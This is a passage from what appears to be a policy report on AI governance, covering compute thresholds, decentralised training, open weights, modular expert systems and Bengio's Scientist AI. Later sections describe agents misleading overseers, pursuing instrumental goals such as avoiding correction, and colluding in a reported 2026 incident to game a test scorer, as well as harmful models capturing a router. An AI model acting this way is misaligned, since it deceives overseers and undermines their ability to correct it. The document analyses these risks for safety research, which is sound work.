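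*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a preprint, points out that earlier work on these risks didn't assess whether anyone could train a leading model on small, scattered machines, or how well countermeasures would work. How serious the risks are depends on the size of the training runs.

INTELLECT-1 had about 10 billion parameters (weights) and performed worse on tests than other models of its size. Models have grown rapidly since then. In March 2026, the Bittensor network announced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model with 70 contributors. 0G Labs (2026) responded with a press release claiming that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model the previous July. The company was promoting itself against a rival, and it called the research peer-reviewed but cited only a preprint. In June 2026, the start-up Pluralis tested an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands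 of mixed chips, including ones from gaming computers, according to *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer.

These projects are further behind the leaders than their parameter counts suggest, because training computation also depends on the amount of data. A common approximation, which Ruiloba Portilla uses, is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If both models had trained on 15 trillion tokens, Caputo's figure for leading models in early 2025, Covenant-72B would have used about 6.5×10^24 FLOP and the 107-billion-parameter model about 9.6×10^24. Both totals are under the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs probably passed in 2025.

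Volunteers can assemble a lot of hardware. Folding@Home, a project that simulated proteins on donated computers, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first to pass 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about four months and one of 10^26 more than three years. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of work, so the real times would be longer.

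The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the results of decentralised training as promising but preliminary, particularly for models of a few billion parameters. It also calls for comparisons of the full cost against ordinary data centres, without which it is hard to say whether the approach can compete. For now, decentralised training threatens low thresholds and future enforcement, but it isn't yet a way to build a leading model in secret.

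### Once the weights are public

An open-weight model avoids these technical difficulties because one company can do all the training in an ordinary data centre. A compute threshold can still apply to that company. But once it publishes the weights, neither the company nor a government can recall them, and anyone with the skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

EU guidelines partly address this by treating anyone who significantly modifies a model as its provider. As an indicative threshold, a modification is significant if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This threshold will miss many important changes, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial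 Intelligence* notes that even cheap adjustments can make a model less safe.

How much open weights matter depends on how far they trail the best closed models. If the gap is two years, governments have time to study a dangerous capability and prepare before anyone can download a model that has it. If it is three months, a rule that binds only the leading developers doesn't achieve much. In early 2025, Caputo put the lag at "a few months or years", a range too wide to settle the question. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI announced o1, but that is one fast case, judged on tests the two companies chose to report. The gap may be longer for the difficult, many-step tasks that agents do.

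Inference scaling makes open weights less important in one respect. If a model needs a lot of computation for every answer to perform well, downloading it for free is less useful to people who can't pay for the computation. Rich users can also get more from the same public model than poor ones.

Open weights can make a model easier for deployers to govern. If the benefits agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the supplier can't withdraw it or change it without warning. The agency can keep the old version, test it repeatedly and give an auditor full access. It also becomes responsible for fixing whatever goes wrong. Publishing the weights takes control away from the developer and the developer's regulator, and gives some of it to whoever runs the model.

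### What governments can still control

The quantity of chips still matters, because low-communication methods change how developers connect their chips but don't reduce the amount of computation a model needs. Kryś and colleagues add that the largest companies can usually adopt any improvement that decentralised projects make and apply it to far more hardware. They therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful for the foreseeable future, and suggest extending them to memory speed and to the connections between chips within one machine. The doubts about networking limits mostly concern the connections between machines, so they are compatible with this suggestion.

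Their argument, from July 2025, addresses decentralisation better than it does Caputo's point. If a new algorithm let developers do much more with the same chips, a country with fewer chips could catch up. One drawback of export restrictions is that they have encouraged China to build its own chip industry, although some analysts note that it had started well before.

Running a model for millions of people also takes specialised hardware. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing weights therefore doesn't spread capability on a large scale, and that governments can still intervene at data centres. This is a good reply to fears about mass use but a poor one to fears about a small group with a single dangerous purpose, because such a group might need only a few dozen chips.

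Even the point about mass use is becoming weaker. *Beyond Training*, a preprint from September 2026, describes newer designs that activate only part of the model for each request. These designs need less communication between chips, so a data centre that runs a leading model looks more like one doing routine work. Many small, inconspicuous installations together might also match one large one. The paper's fallback is to govern the chips through their hardware.

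Governments can also supplement thresholds. Ord considers adding a lower one, for example 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would cover DeepSeek-R1, but it would make the rule more complicated and the boundary less clear. He also considers testing capabilities directly, with a generous inference budget. The EU can do this under its existing law because the Commission can designate a model regardless of its training computation, and the Act's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account. California would have to amend SB 53 to do the same.

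Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select, run their safety tests at that budget, and keep full records of a model's reasoning in high-risk uses. These steps need no scientific breakthrough, but the first works only where the provider controls the hardware, so open-weight models would need a written disclosure instead. None of the three would address a distilled model whose training stays below the threshold.

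Together, these changes make the threshold a way to decide which models to examine more closely. This is more defensible than treating it as a measure of danger, but it removes much of the appeal of regulating by compute. Counting chips is easy and fairly objective, whereas testing capabilities requires experts, access and judgement that a regulator with a small staff lacks.

### Few control points, few owners

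Supply chain concentration is one of the four properties that make compute governable, so a regulator who relies on that concentration has a reason to want it to last, as do the companies at the control points. Critics of licences for large training runs warn that licensing could keep out competitors and let the leading companies shape the rules in their own favour. Three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, already dominate cloud computing outside China, and most major developers belong to one of them or depend on a partnership with one.

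*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), a preprint, proposes a training method for consumer hardware and explicitly aims to overcome this bottleneck, so that networks of smaller groups can build capable models. Kryś and colleagues see benefits in this, including protection against political and economic dependence on a few providers. Decentralised methods could also let hospitals or individuals contribute to a model without handing over their private data.

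Having few control points makes AI easier to govern only for whoever holds them. The United States can restrict advanced chips because so much of the supply chain is American or allied. A country with no large data centres and no part in making chips has much less influence, and relying on foreign providers exposes it to price rises and political pressure. Within a country, the government may easily find a company that controls most of the computing power but struggle to overrule it.

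Both mistakes would be difficult to correct. Nobody can recall published weights or shut down a true peer-to-peer network, and a few very rich companies could resist later attempts to reduce their power. Governments have some time, because decentralised projects remain well behind the largest training runs in scale.

One way to use that time is to spread access to computing power without hiding where the chips are. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU have started public programmes that provide computing for AI research. A university or small company can train a model in a public data centre that the government knows about, measures and can shut down. Programmes that hand out credits for existing cloud companies are quicker to set up, but they strengthen those same few companies.

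## Specialised and modular systems in place of one general model

A university with computing time at a public data centre still couldn't train a rival to the largest general models, but it could train a small model that does one job well. Some researchers think small models would also be easier to govern. The most modest proposal is to use a narrow tool wherever one will do. A more ambitious proposal would connect many expert models into a single system, and another would let independent groups contribute the models.

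All of these proposals face two objections. General models often perform better than specialised ones, and several models together can behave in ways that none of them does alone.

### A narrow tool where one will do

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues for narrow tools in policing. The preprint relies on earlier research and reports no new experiment. The usual guidance is that police AI should be accurate, fair, explainable and accountable. Relins and Birks argue that developers of narrow tools could meet these expectations because they would already have done most of the necessary work to build the tool.

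The benefits agency's classifier, which sorts claims into "pay", "refuse" or "review", shows how this works. Before training it, someone has to define the task and collect past claims labelled with the right answer. Training reduces the gap between the model's answers and those labels, which the developer can measure as an error rate. An auditor can calculate the rate separately for students, pensioners and self-employed people, and the developer can adjust the training data if the rate is higher for one group. The inputs are a fixed list, such as income, rent and household size, so an analyst can change one at a time and see what affects the result. The output is a single label, so the agency can say exactly which part of the process the software handles and which part the caseworker handles.

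Narrow tools are also slow and expensive to build, which Relins and Birks count as an advantage for governance. A developer needs labelled data and specialist engineers, so there are few enough tools for regulators to keep up with. Research also accumulates around each type of tool. One police force can learn from a study of facial recognition in another, because the task is the same. With a general model, each new application requires only a prompt.

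If the agency asks a general model to summarise a claimant's file, there is no single right answer to compare the summary with. The summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence is true. Bias can appear in word choice, as when a model describes one ethnic group as "aggressive" and another as "distressed", and a table of error rates won't show this. The model can also explain its answer fluently, but Relins and Birks cite experiments in which such explanations often didn't reflect what had determined the answer.

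Human review becomes harder too. A caseworker can weigh a classifier's label against information the classifier didn't have, but to check a summary of a 60-page file properly, they have to read the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. This is probably the paper's most important point, because human review is the safeguard that public bodies most often promise. The point also fits the lending study by Simons and Broniatowski, where the risk framework suited a conventional scoring model much better than a language-model copilot.

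A narrow tool can still be unsafe. Its bounded task makes errors easier to measure, but someone has to measure them. Relins and Birks acknowledge the poor record of some narrow tools in criminal justice. The Australian system that unlawfully cancelled income support also had a fairly narrow task, yet quality checks missed its errors.

### When a general model is acceptable

Relins and Birks propose a rule of "technological parsimony", under which an organisation should build a narrow tool if one can address the problem and it has the data, methods and expertise to do so. They expect this will often be impossible because the data don't exist, the task is too new or the cost is too high. The organisation can then consider a general model, but it should record why it needs one, so that it doesn't choose one for convenience alone.

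For policing, Relins and Birks add a much stricter condition, that forces pause all operational use of general models until researchers have methods and findings adequate for the particular police tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence was sufficient and could suspend its approval if a supplier changed the model. Even a force that had carefully documented its need for a general model would have to wait. They expect the same problems in other public services but recommend the pause only for policing.

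They also count any product built on a general model as general-purpose, however narrow the product looks. If a general model performs even one step in a longer process, such as extracting dates from a letter, the whole process counts as general-purpose.

This definition seems too strict for judging accuracy. If the agency allows a general model to answer only "pay", "refuse" or "review" and tests it on 5,000 past claims, it will get an error rate for each group of claimants, as it would for the classifier. The supplier might later change the model and make the results obsolete, but the agency could avoid this by running a fixed open-weight model on its own machines. So how bounded the task is matters at least as much as how general the model is. The strict definition makes more sense for summaries and drafted letters. It also stops suppliers from presenting a chatbot as a specialised tool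 by giving it a new name and a simpler screen.

Parsimony also sets no standard for how well a narrow tool must perform, so a tool can "address" a problem much less well than a general model would.

### A society of experts

A single narrow tool can't handle a case that involves several fields. For such cases, Belova and colleagues propose a society of models in which each expert is a small language model with further training in one field.

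Much of that training depends on a knowledge graph, a set of facts that each link two things by a relation. A medical graph might record that a drug blocks an enzyme and that the enzyme contributes to a disease. Software can follow these links to generate practice questions, such as which disease the drug might treat. Because the graph contains the chain of links behind each answer, software can also use it to grade the steps of a model's reasoning, not only its conclusion.

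A request to the finished system would go through four stages:

1. The orchestrator, a small general model, works out what the user wants and asks for any missing details.
2. It decides which experts to call, and in what order. For a patient with diabetic kidney disease, the medicines expert needs to know how well the kidneys are working before it can check whether a drug is safe.
3. The experts consult each other where their fields overlap.
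4. A separate stage combines their answers, looks for contradictions and checks the result against outside rules, such as clinical guidelines. If too much remains uncertain, it passes the case to a person.

Belova and colleagues claim several benefits for governance. Investigators could often trace a failure to one expert, a routing decision, a connection between models or the final check. Specialists could test each expert by the standards of its field and update it when the field changed. Hospitals, universities and companies could build and audit their own experts. Many of these would be small enough to run on a phone, which would reduce dependence on a few cloud companies.

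Regulators who rely on computing-power thresholds might find such a system harder to govern. Training an expert model with 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.2×10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation, roughly an eighth of the EU threshold. A system of such models could become very capable without any one of them reaching the threshold.

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the basic idea earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could surpass people at almost every task as a collection of services, each with a bounded job, without anyone having to build a single agent with broad goals of its own. Drexler was mainly concerned with safety, while Belova and colleagues emphasise energy use and depth of reasoning. The market has since moved largely towards general models.

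### What the researchers have built so far

The group behind the proposal has built several components but not the society itself. One is GraphMERT, a program that extracts a knowledge graph from text and records the sentence that supports each fact. In another project, researchers generated more than 24,000 practice problems from a medical graph and used them to train a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Belova and colleagues, the model clearly outperformed larger general models on 3,675 questions from 15 areas of medicine. They also report that a 14-billion-parameter model, trained using the graph to grade its output, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest medical reasoning problems.

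These results are evidence that a larger general model does not always perform better. However, they come from the group's own earlier papers and from medicine, which has unusually well-organised reference material. Both companies have since released newer models. The group has also applied for patents on several of these methods, so it has a financial interest in the approach.

There is much less evidence for the governance benefits. Belova and colleagues cite a routing method by other researchers that improved performance by 1.8% to 8.2% while using less computation. This suggests that routing can work, but not that an auditor could identify which expert caused a mistake. They also acknowledge that experts that simply exchange ordinary text could misinterpret each other's messages, duplicate work and leave conflicts unresolved. They list difficulty integrating and coordinating the models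 as the main risk.

The proposal also conflicts with the strict definition that Relins and Birks use. The orchestrator is a general model, and developers would often adapt the experts from general models such as Llama. Under that definition, the whole society would count as one general-purpose system, so dividing it into experts wouldn't exempt it from the pause on such systems in policing.

### Sixty-one models from separate contributors

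In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system of models from many contributors. (The lead author, Shangbin Feng, is not the Feng who proposed the levels of autonomy.) The team contacted 236 academic researchers and received 61 small language models the researchers had trained for their own work. The contributors didn't have to share their data or coordinate with each other, whereas in decentralised training many parties work on a single model.

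The team ranked the models on a separate set of questions, kept the best 32, and combined between 2 and 32 of them using 14 existing methods. These methods work at three levels:

- **Routing** chooses a model to answer each question. In one variant, several models take turns writing parts of the answer.
- **Exchange of text** lets the models read, judge or revise each other's answers. Some versions also train the models on the results.
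- **Merging** combines the models' weights into a single new model. This requires every model to have the same structure, so the team first trained a separate copy of one 7-billion-parameter model to imitate each contribution.

Most of the comparison models came from the same period as the contributions. They included Llama 3.1 405B, which has 2.38 times as many parameters as all 32 contributed models combined, and Marin, a single model that several parties trained together. The team also compared each system with the best individual contribution.

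Performance rose by an average of 28.78% as the systems grew from 2 to 32 models. The most successful systems beat the strongest comparison model by up to 15.42%, averaged over five areas, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.09% to 21.13%. The best result in each area shows that the gains were very uneven:

| Area | Best combined system | Strongest comparison model | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
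| General questions | 0.813 | 0.785 | 3.5% |
| Reasoning | 0.797 | 0.757 | 5.2% |
| Knowledge | 0.370 | 0.348 | 6.3% |
| Safety | 0.690 | 0.566 | 21.9% |
| Following instructions | 12.22 | 8.36 | 46.2% |

The last row raises the average considerably. Another AI model gave the scores in that row on a scale with no natural zero, so the percentage means little. Checks with other judges mostly confirmed that the combined system did better, but they did not confirm the size of the gain. Across the other four areas, the best systems gained about 9% on average.

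Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement. When Feng and colleagues kept the number of models at eight, the most diverse groups did 13.8% better on average than the least diverse. Combined systems also did well on tests about culture and values. On one that asks whether a situation supports or opposes a particular value, the best system scored 77%, and the comparison models scored 54% to 56%. Recognising people's values is different from giving those people a say in how the system works, which the experiment didn't attempt.

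### Whether contributors are accountable

Feng and colleagues argue that contributors keep some power because their models remain separate and identifiable. A contributor could refuse to take part, allow only certain uses or withdraw a model later. But the researchers assembled and ran every system themselves, and they say they did not implement collective governance. Contributors took part by agreeing to let the researchers use models they had already released.

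A contributor can be identifiable without being accountable in Bovens's sense. A researcher who released a mathematics model two years ago has no duty to explain anything to a tenant whose claim the model helped to refuse. Holding the researcher responsible would often also be unfair, since the agency chose to use the model for benefits decisions. Feng and colleagues recognise that having many contributors complicates responsibility for harm, but leave the problem to future work.

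The tenant should be able to hold the agency responsible for the whole system. Knowing who supplied each part is mostly useful to the agency, which may need the supplier to repair a fault or pay for the damage. The agency can rely on the supplier to do so only if their contract requires it.

### Whether removing a model removes its influence

How easily people can trace or remove a contribution depends on how contributions are combined. The comparison below follows from how the methods work, but the researchers did not test it.

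| Method | Tracing an answer | Removing a contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Routing to one model | Easy, because one model wrote the answer | Take the model off the list, and retrain the router if it learned from that model's results |
| Exchange of text without training | Partly possible, because logs can show each draft, but the models borrow from each other | Stop calling the model |
| Joint training or merging | Difficult, because the final weights reflect many models | Rebuild the system without the model |

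Deleting a contributor's original file doesn't change a merged model that already exists. The copy trained to imitate the contribution would also remain unless someone deleted it, and other models that learned from the contributor's judgements could retain some of its influence in their weights. Feng and colleagues measured how much each model added by comparing systems built with and without it. This is a reasonable measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show how much of a model's influence would remain in a finished system. A contributor who wanted to leave would therefore depend on the operator to rebuild the system, and the operator might refuse because of the cost.

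The three methods with the highest average ranking make this problem worse, because they all train the contributed models or change their weights. Routing keeps contributions much more separate, but its performance often stopped improving or declined as the number of models grew, because it became harder to choose the right model.

Simple routing was also easy to subvert. Feng and colleagues put two deliberately harmful models into a group of eight. The router, which chose models by their descriptions, sent them between 82% and 93% of the questions, and the system's score on a truthfulness test fell from 65% to 19%. Two methods that combined several models' answers showed no comparable decline. The harmful models would have been easy to identify afterwards from the router's records, but routing did little to limit the damage.

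Exchanging text without training is a possible compromise. It scored best on reasoning, resisted the harmful models and allows a clean withdrawal. But with 32 models, it takes 65 model calls to answer one question.

### How much performance matters

The evidence that general models perform better depends heavily on the task. Feng and colleagues also compared their systems with four leading open models from 2026. The combined systems beat all four on 5 of the 15 tests, including factual recall and safety, while the newer models led on mathematics and other tasks that need a lot of reasoning. The team expects combinations of newer models to keep up, which is plausible but untested. The comparison leaves out the closed models that most workplace agents use.

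Specialised systems probably do best when an organisation has good data and receives many similar cases, while general models have an advantage with unusual ones. For example, a claimant might send an agency a letter in Portuguese explaining that her income stopped for two months while she cared for her father. A general model could probably interpret the letter, but a classifier that accepts only income, rent and household size couldn't process it. This limitation may not matter much if the agency automatically sends such letters to a caseworker.

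A general model may make fewer mistakes than a specialised one and still have more of them go uncorrected. Suppose the general agent gets 2% of the agency's 36,000 annual claims wrong (720 errors) and the classifier gets 3% wrong (1,080 errors). If staff can correct 30% of the agent's errors and 70% of the classifier's, 504 of the agent's errors remain and 324 of the classifier's. These numbers are invented, and a large enough difference in accuracy would reverse the result. If the agent got 1% of claims wrong and the classifier 10%, the classifier would leave far more tenants with a wrong decision, even though its errors are easier to correct.

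An agency that prefers the narrow tool should therefore estimate both numbers. Most public tests of AI models measure only the first.

### What the parts do together

Feng and colleagues provide direct evidence that a combination of models can do things that none of them can do alone. Their combined systems solved more than 15% of the problems that all 32 models had failed on their own. Giving the best single model 32 attempts would account for less than 4%. They also found no consistent relationship between how well a model performed alone and how much it added to a system.

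This helps performance, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify each module and then treat the whole system as safe. The experiment shows that testing the parts separately can miss abilities of the whole, though it used ordinary test questions and so doesn't show that harmful abilities emerge in the same way.

Much simpler interactions can also cause harm. Suppose one component at the benefits agency correctly reads a weekly wage of £400 from a payslip, and the next treats it as a monthly wage. The tenant earns about £1,730 a month, so the agency pays her too much and later demands the money back. Each component could pass its own tests, because the fault is in the connection between them.

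Errors can also accumulate. If a system needs all three of its components to be right, and each is right 98% of the time with independent errors, the system will be right about 94% of the time. Over 36,000 claims, about 2,100 would contain at least one error, compared with 720 for a single component. A good final check would reduce that number, so much of the case for the society of experts depends on a check that nobody has yet tested at that scale.

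A single narrow tool largely avoids this problem, though it still interacts with the caseworkers who use it. Engineers can inspect the connections in a system of experts and require every wage to include its time period, but a merged model has no such connections. General models also have complicated internal interactions, and agents add tools and other software, so the objection doesn't show that one large model is easier to govern. It does limit the claim that an organisation can replace one expert without disturbing the rest. The organisation may not have to retrain the others, but it should test the whole system again.

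### Which option suits the benefits agency

The agency has thousands of past claims and a small set of possible decisions, so parsimony favours the narrow classifier. But the past decisions show what caseworkers did, which wasn't always correct. If caseworkers wrongly refused many self-employed people, the classifier could learn to do the same and still score well against those decisions. To get a meaningful error rate, the agency would need experienced staff to decide a sample of claims again without seeing the original result.

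The agency may not need machine learning to calculate entitlements, because the law already states the rules and programmers can write them as ordinary code. When parliament raises the income limit, the programmers can change one number instead of retraining a classifier.

The modular option, in which narrow components handle the documents and ordinary code applies the rules, therefore looks better than the classifier or the general agent. Routine claims go through the same steps each time, so the agency could fix the order in advance and do without an orchestrator. Staff could check the document-reading component against a thousand payslips they had read themselves. For letters that no narrow tool can handle, the agency could rely on caseworkers, or use a general model for that step and record why. Under the definition Relins and Birks use, adding the general model would make the whole system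 general-purpose. The agency would then have to test whether mistakes in reading letters affect the final decisions.

The participatory approach could help if many benefits offices wanted to work together. An office with many seasonal farm workers could contribute a model that handles irregular wages without sharing its claimants' files. The offices should agree beforehand who is accountable to claimants and who pays to rebuild the system if a model has to be withdrawn. If a court later found that one office had trained its model on unlawful refusals, the others could stop using that model, provided they had kept it separate. If they had merged it with their own, they would need a replacement system or enough caseworkers to process claims until they had rebuilt theirs.

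## Predictors without goals in place of autonomous agents

A component that reads payslips can make mistakes, but it won't behave better because an auditor is watching, as a capable agent might. Some researchers therefore want developers to build AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals. The most detailed proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025. Some evidence supports their case against agents, but their alternative is still almost entirely theoretical.

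### Why an agent might influence its overseers

After reinforcement learning, a system keeps behaving as if the scores it received in training still counted. In his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio calls such systems "goal-seeking" in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, without claiming that they have intentions or feelings.

A system may end up pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, the stated goal has loopholes. If the benefits agency rewarded its agent for closing claims quickly, the agent could raise its score by refusing every complicated one. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and tests but the wrong behaviour later.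 If all the short forms in the training data came from eligible students, the agent might learn to approve short forms.

A classifier can also learn something its developers didn't intend, but an agent chooses actions for their effects, and its overseers can affect whether it succeeds. Staying in operation, keeping its access and avoiding correction would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so researchers call them instrumental goals. Training could therefore produce an agent that pursues them even though nobody asked it to.

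An agent scored on closing claims would do better if caseworkers never noticed its bad refusals, so it could learn to write explanations that discourage them from looking. Unlike an opaque classifier, which leaves an auditor with too little information, such an agent could give the auditor false information, and could do it more skilfully as it became more capable. Rost had this kind of system in mind when suggesting that adapting to oversight matters more than capability.

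Bengio adds that unintended goals can come from other parts of training. In pretraining, models learn to imitate text by people who had goals, including protecting themselves. Developers then reward answers that human raters approve of, and raters may approve of flattering answers as well as honest ones.

Developers can reduce an AI system's agency without eliminating it. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting an agent's knowledge to one field, narrowing the actions it can take, or limiting how far ahead it can plan.

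The argument combines theory with laboratory examples, which don't establish how often ordinary agents will mislead their supervisors. The 2025 paper bases its policy conclusion on the precautionary principle, since the harm could be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. That is a good reason to fund research into alternatives, but a weaker reason for a benefits office to reject an agent that can only draft letters.

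### What the Hugging Face incident adds

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents working against the people who ran them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test communicated with each other although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Bengio argues that reward-seeking would lead agents to cooperate like this whenever their goals overlap.

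The incident shows that current agents can pursue a score in ways nobody requested and try to mislead a process they expect to check their work. Before July, a sceptic could fairly say that most examples came from artificial experiments with one or a few models.

The July incident doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the misbehaviour. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied what the agents did in July but did not investigate earlier incidents during training. Nobody ran the same test on an equally capable model trained in another way. Many of the agents had also received impossible tasks by mistake, so the design of the test probably contributed. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs, so the question is still open. Bengio presents his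 explanations as hypotheses.

### Scientist AI and its three uses

Scientist AI is Bengio's name for a system that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. In the version that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, one part generates theories to explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could model people who lie, scheme or plan without doing any of these things itself.

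They expect the predictor to have three main uses. As a tool for scientists, it could help find hypotheses and choose experiments. It could also help design more capable AI, a job they consider too dangerous for agents. Finally, it could serve as a guardrail for agents that companies build anyway, by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. At the benefits agency, a guardrail could stop a refusal letter likely to lead to a wrongful eviction and send the claim to a caseworker.

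The guardrail is the least ambitious of these uses for governance, because it leaves the agent in place. That also makes it the easiest to sell, since a company could keep its agent.

### How the predictor would work

The 2025 paper contains no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) provides a formal version. It is a preprint from LawZero's own team, which has a stake in the approach.

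The design starts with software that would rewrite each source before training. Most text records what somebody said, which may be false, so the software would attribute claims to whoever made them. For example, "The Earth is accelerating upward" would become "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward". The new sentence is true even though the claim is false. The software would record a statement as plain fact only if it came from a direct measurement, an executed calculation or a proof.

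The model can then treat a claim as evidence. Suppose that 20% of the agency's tenants have lost their income. Of those, 90% send a letter saying so, and 5% of the other tenants falsely send the same letter. Out of 1,000 tenants, 180 write truthfully and 40 don't, so there is about an 82% chance that a given letter is true. The proposed predictor would learn to estimate this chance, whereas a model trained to imitate would learn how such letters are worded.

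This calculation is a small case of Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible explanation (the prior) and adjusts it according to how well the explanation fits the data. The adjusted probabilities are called the posterior. Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor to estimate the posterior for any statement in ordinary language as closely as possible. They call its answers honest because the answers depend only on the prior, the data and the model, and not on what anyone will do with them, though an honest answer in this sense can still be wrong.

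For harder questions, a second model, the explainer, generates statements that might account for the evidence, such as "her employer closed in March". The predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several such sets of statements. Whenever a record contains someone's claim that X, the explainer must include "X is true" among the possibilities. The predictor then has to estimate how likely X itself is, and an auditor gets a list of reasons to check.

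The central safety rule, consequence-invariance, is that training must never reward, rank or select a predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also bars the developer from releasing two versions and keeping whichever forecast better. Later events can enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

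The formal definition relies on swapping future outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely. A training process that doesn't favour any future outcome should treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. The paper gives the example of a marker on a number line that each published forecast can nudge left or right. A predictor that pushed the marker towards 5 from both sides would break the symmetry, because swapping left and right would turn it into one that pushed towards −5. A predictor that pushed the marker towards 0 would be unchanged by the swap, so the rule wouldn't exclude it. The protection is therefore partial, and it depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. Bengio and colleagues also accept that outsiders would find it hard to test whether a training process meets the definition.

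Finally, ordinary code, which the paper calls the scaffold, surrounds the predictor. It determines what to ask the predictor, whether to use other tools and what to release, and its rules must be explicit so that people can audit them. Under one of these rules, the guardrail, the code uses the predictor before releasing an answer to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise that probability by more than a set amount, the code withholds it. Unlike a gatekeeper that enforces fixed rules, the guardrail is only as reliable as the predictor's estimates.

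### A forecast that changes what it predicts

Suppose the benefits agency has an emergency fund for tenants facing eviction and publishes a monthly forecast of the chance that the fund will run out. The chance is 10% if the agency publishes no forecast or any figure below 50%. If it publishes 50% or more, worried tenants apply early and the chance rises to 99%.

Two forecasts would be accurate here. If the agency publishes 10%, the chance stays at 10%, and if it publishes 99%, the chance becomes 99%. Suppose the developer rewards the system for the accuracy of its published forecasts, measured by the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the fund runs out, 0 if it doesn't). The average error is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. Training would favour the forecast that empties the fund, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. The system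 would behave as if it had the goal of causing a shortage, although the developer rewarded only accuracy.

A consequence-invariant process doesn't give this reward. Instead, the predictor separately estimates what would happen if the agency published 10%, 99% or nothing. The outer code then looks for a figure that would still be right after people reacted to it. If there are several, it chooses by an explicit rule, such as the lowest risk of harm, and so would publish 10%.

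The guardrail would also block the 99% forecast, because publishing it would raise the odds of a shortage by far more than any sensible limit. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. Publishing 99% changes the odds of a shortage from 1:9 to 99:1, an 891-fold increase, or about 6.8 in log-odds.

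The 2025 proposal's simpler remedy was to make predictions as if the system didn't exist or had no effect on the world. That also gives 10% in this example, but it can mislead. If every percentage point in the published figure added half a point to the real chance, publishing 10% would raise the chance to 15%, and only a forecast of 20% would be correct once published. Sometimes no figure would be correct, for example if a high forecast led the council to top up the fund and a low one didn't. The 2026 design would then release the figure closest to the chance that would result from publishing it, or release nothing.

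### The safety bound

A predictor with a perfectly honest training target could still turn out badly, because no real training run reaches the target exactly. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor along the way:

chance of a dangerous predictor at any step of training ≤ *C* × *R*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Harmful event | An outcome that the designers specify in advance, such as the system escaping human oversight |
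| Dangerous predictor | One that, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than the designers accept, compared with a system that never answers |
| Loss band | A group of predictors that are about equally far from the honest target, as measured by the training error |
| *R* | The largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training |
| *C* | The most that training can multiply this share within any loss band |

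The proof is short. At any step, the predictor is in some loss band. The dangerous share of each band was at most *R* at the start, and training has multiplied it by at most *C*, so the chance is at most *C* × *R* whichever band the predictor is in. If one predictor in a million was dangerous at the start and training could make them at most 100 times more common, the chance would be no more than one in 10,000. If training could make them a million times more common, the bound would be 100%, which is no protection. (These numbers are invented.)

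Almost everything therefore depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all, to harm those users severely. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

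The paper presents this figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a critic would dispute independence, because one mistaken belief, for instance that agreeing with a distressed person is always harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors together. The paper's technical appendix acknowledges that this rarity could disappear if harmful errors follow directions that the training error barely penalises.

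The full safety argument makes these assumptions:

- The harm requires many coordinated errors or very large ones. If a single ordinary mistake could cause it, the argument doesn't apply.
- Dangerous predictors are rare among predictors with a similar training error.
- Training doesn't make them much more common. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect this but not a proof of it.
- The prior and the data are neutral, so nobody has selected them to push the answers towards some outcome.
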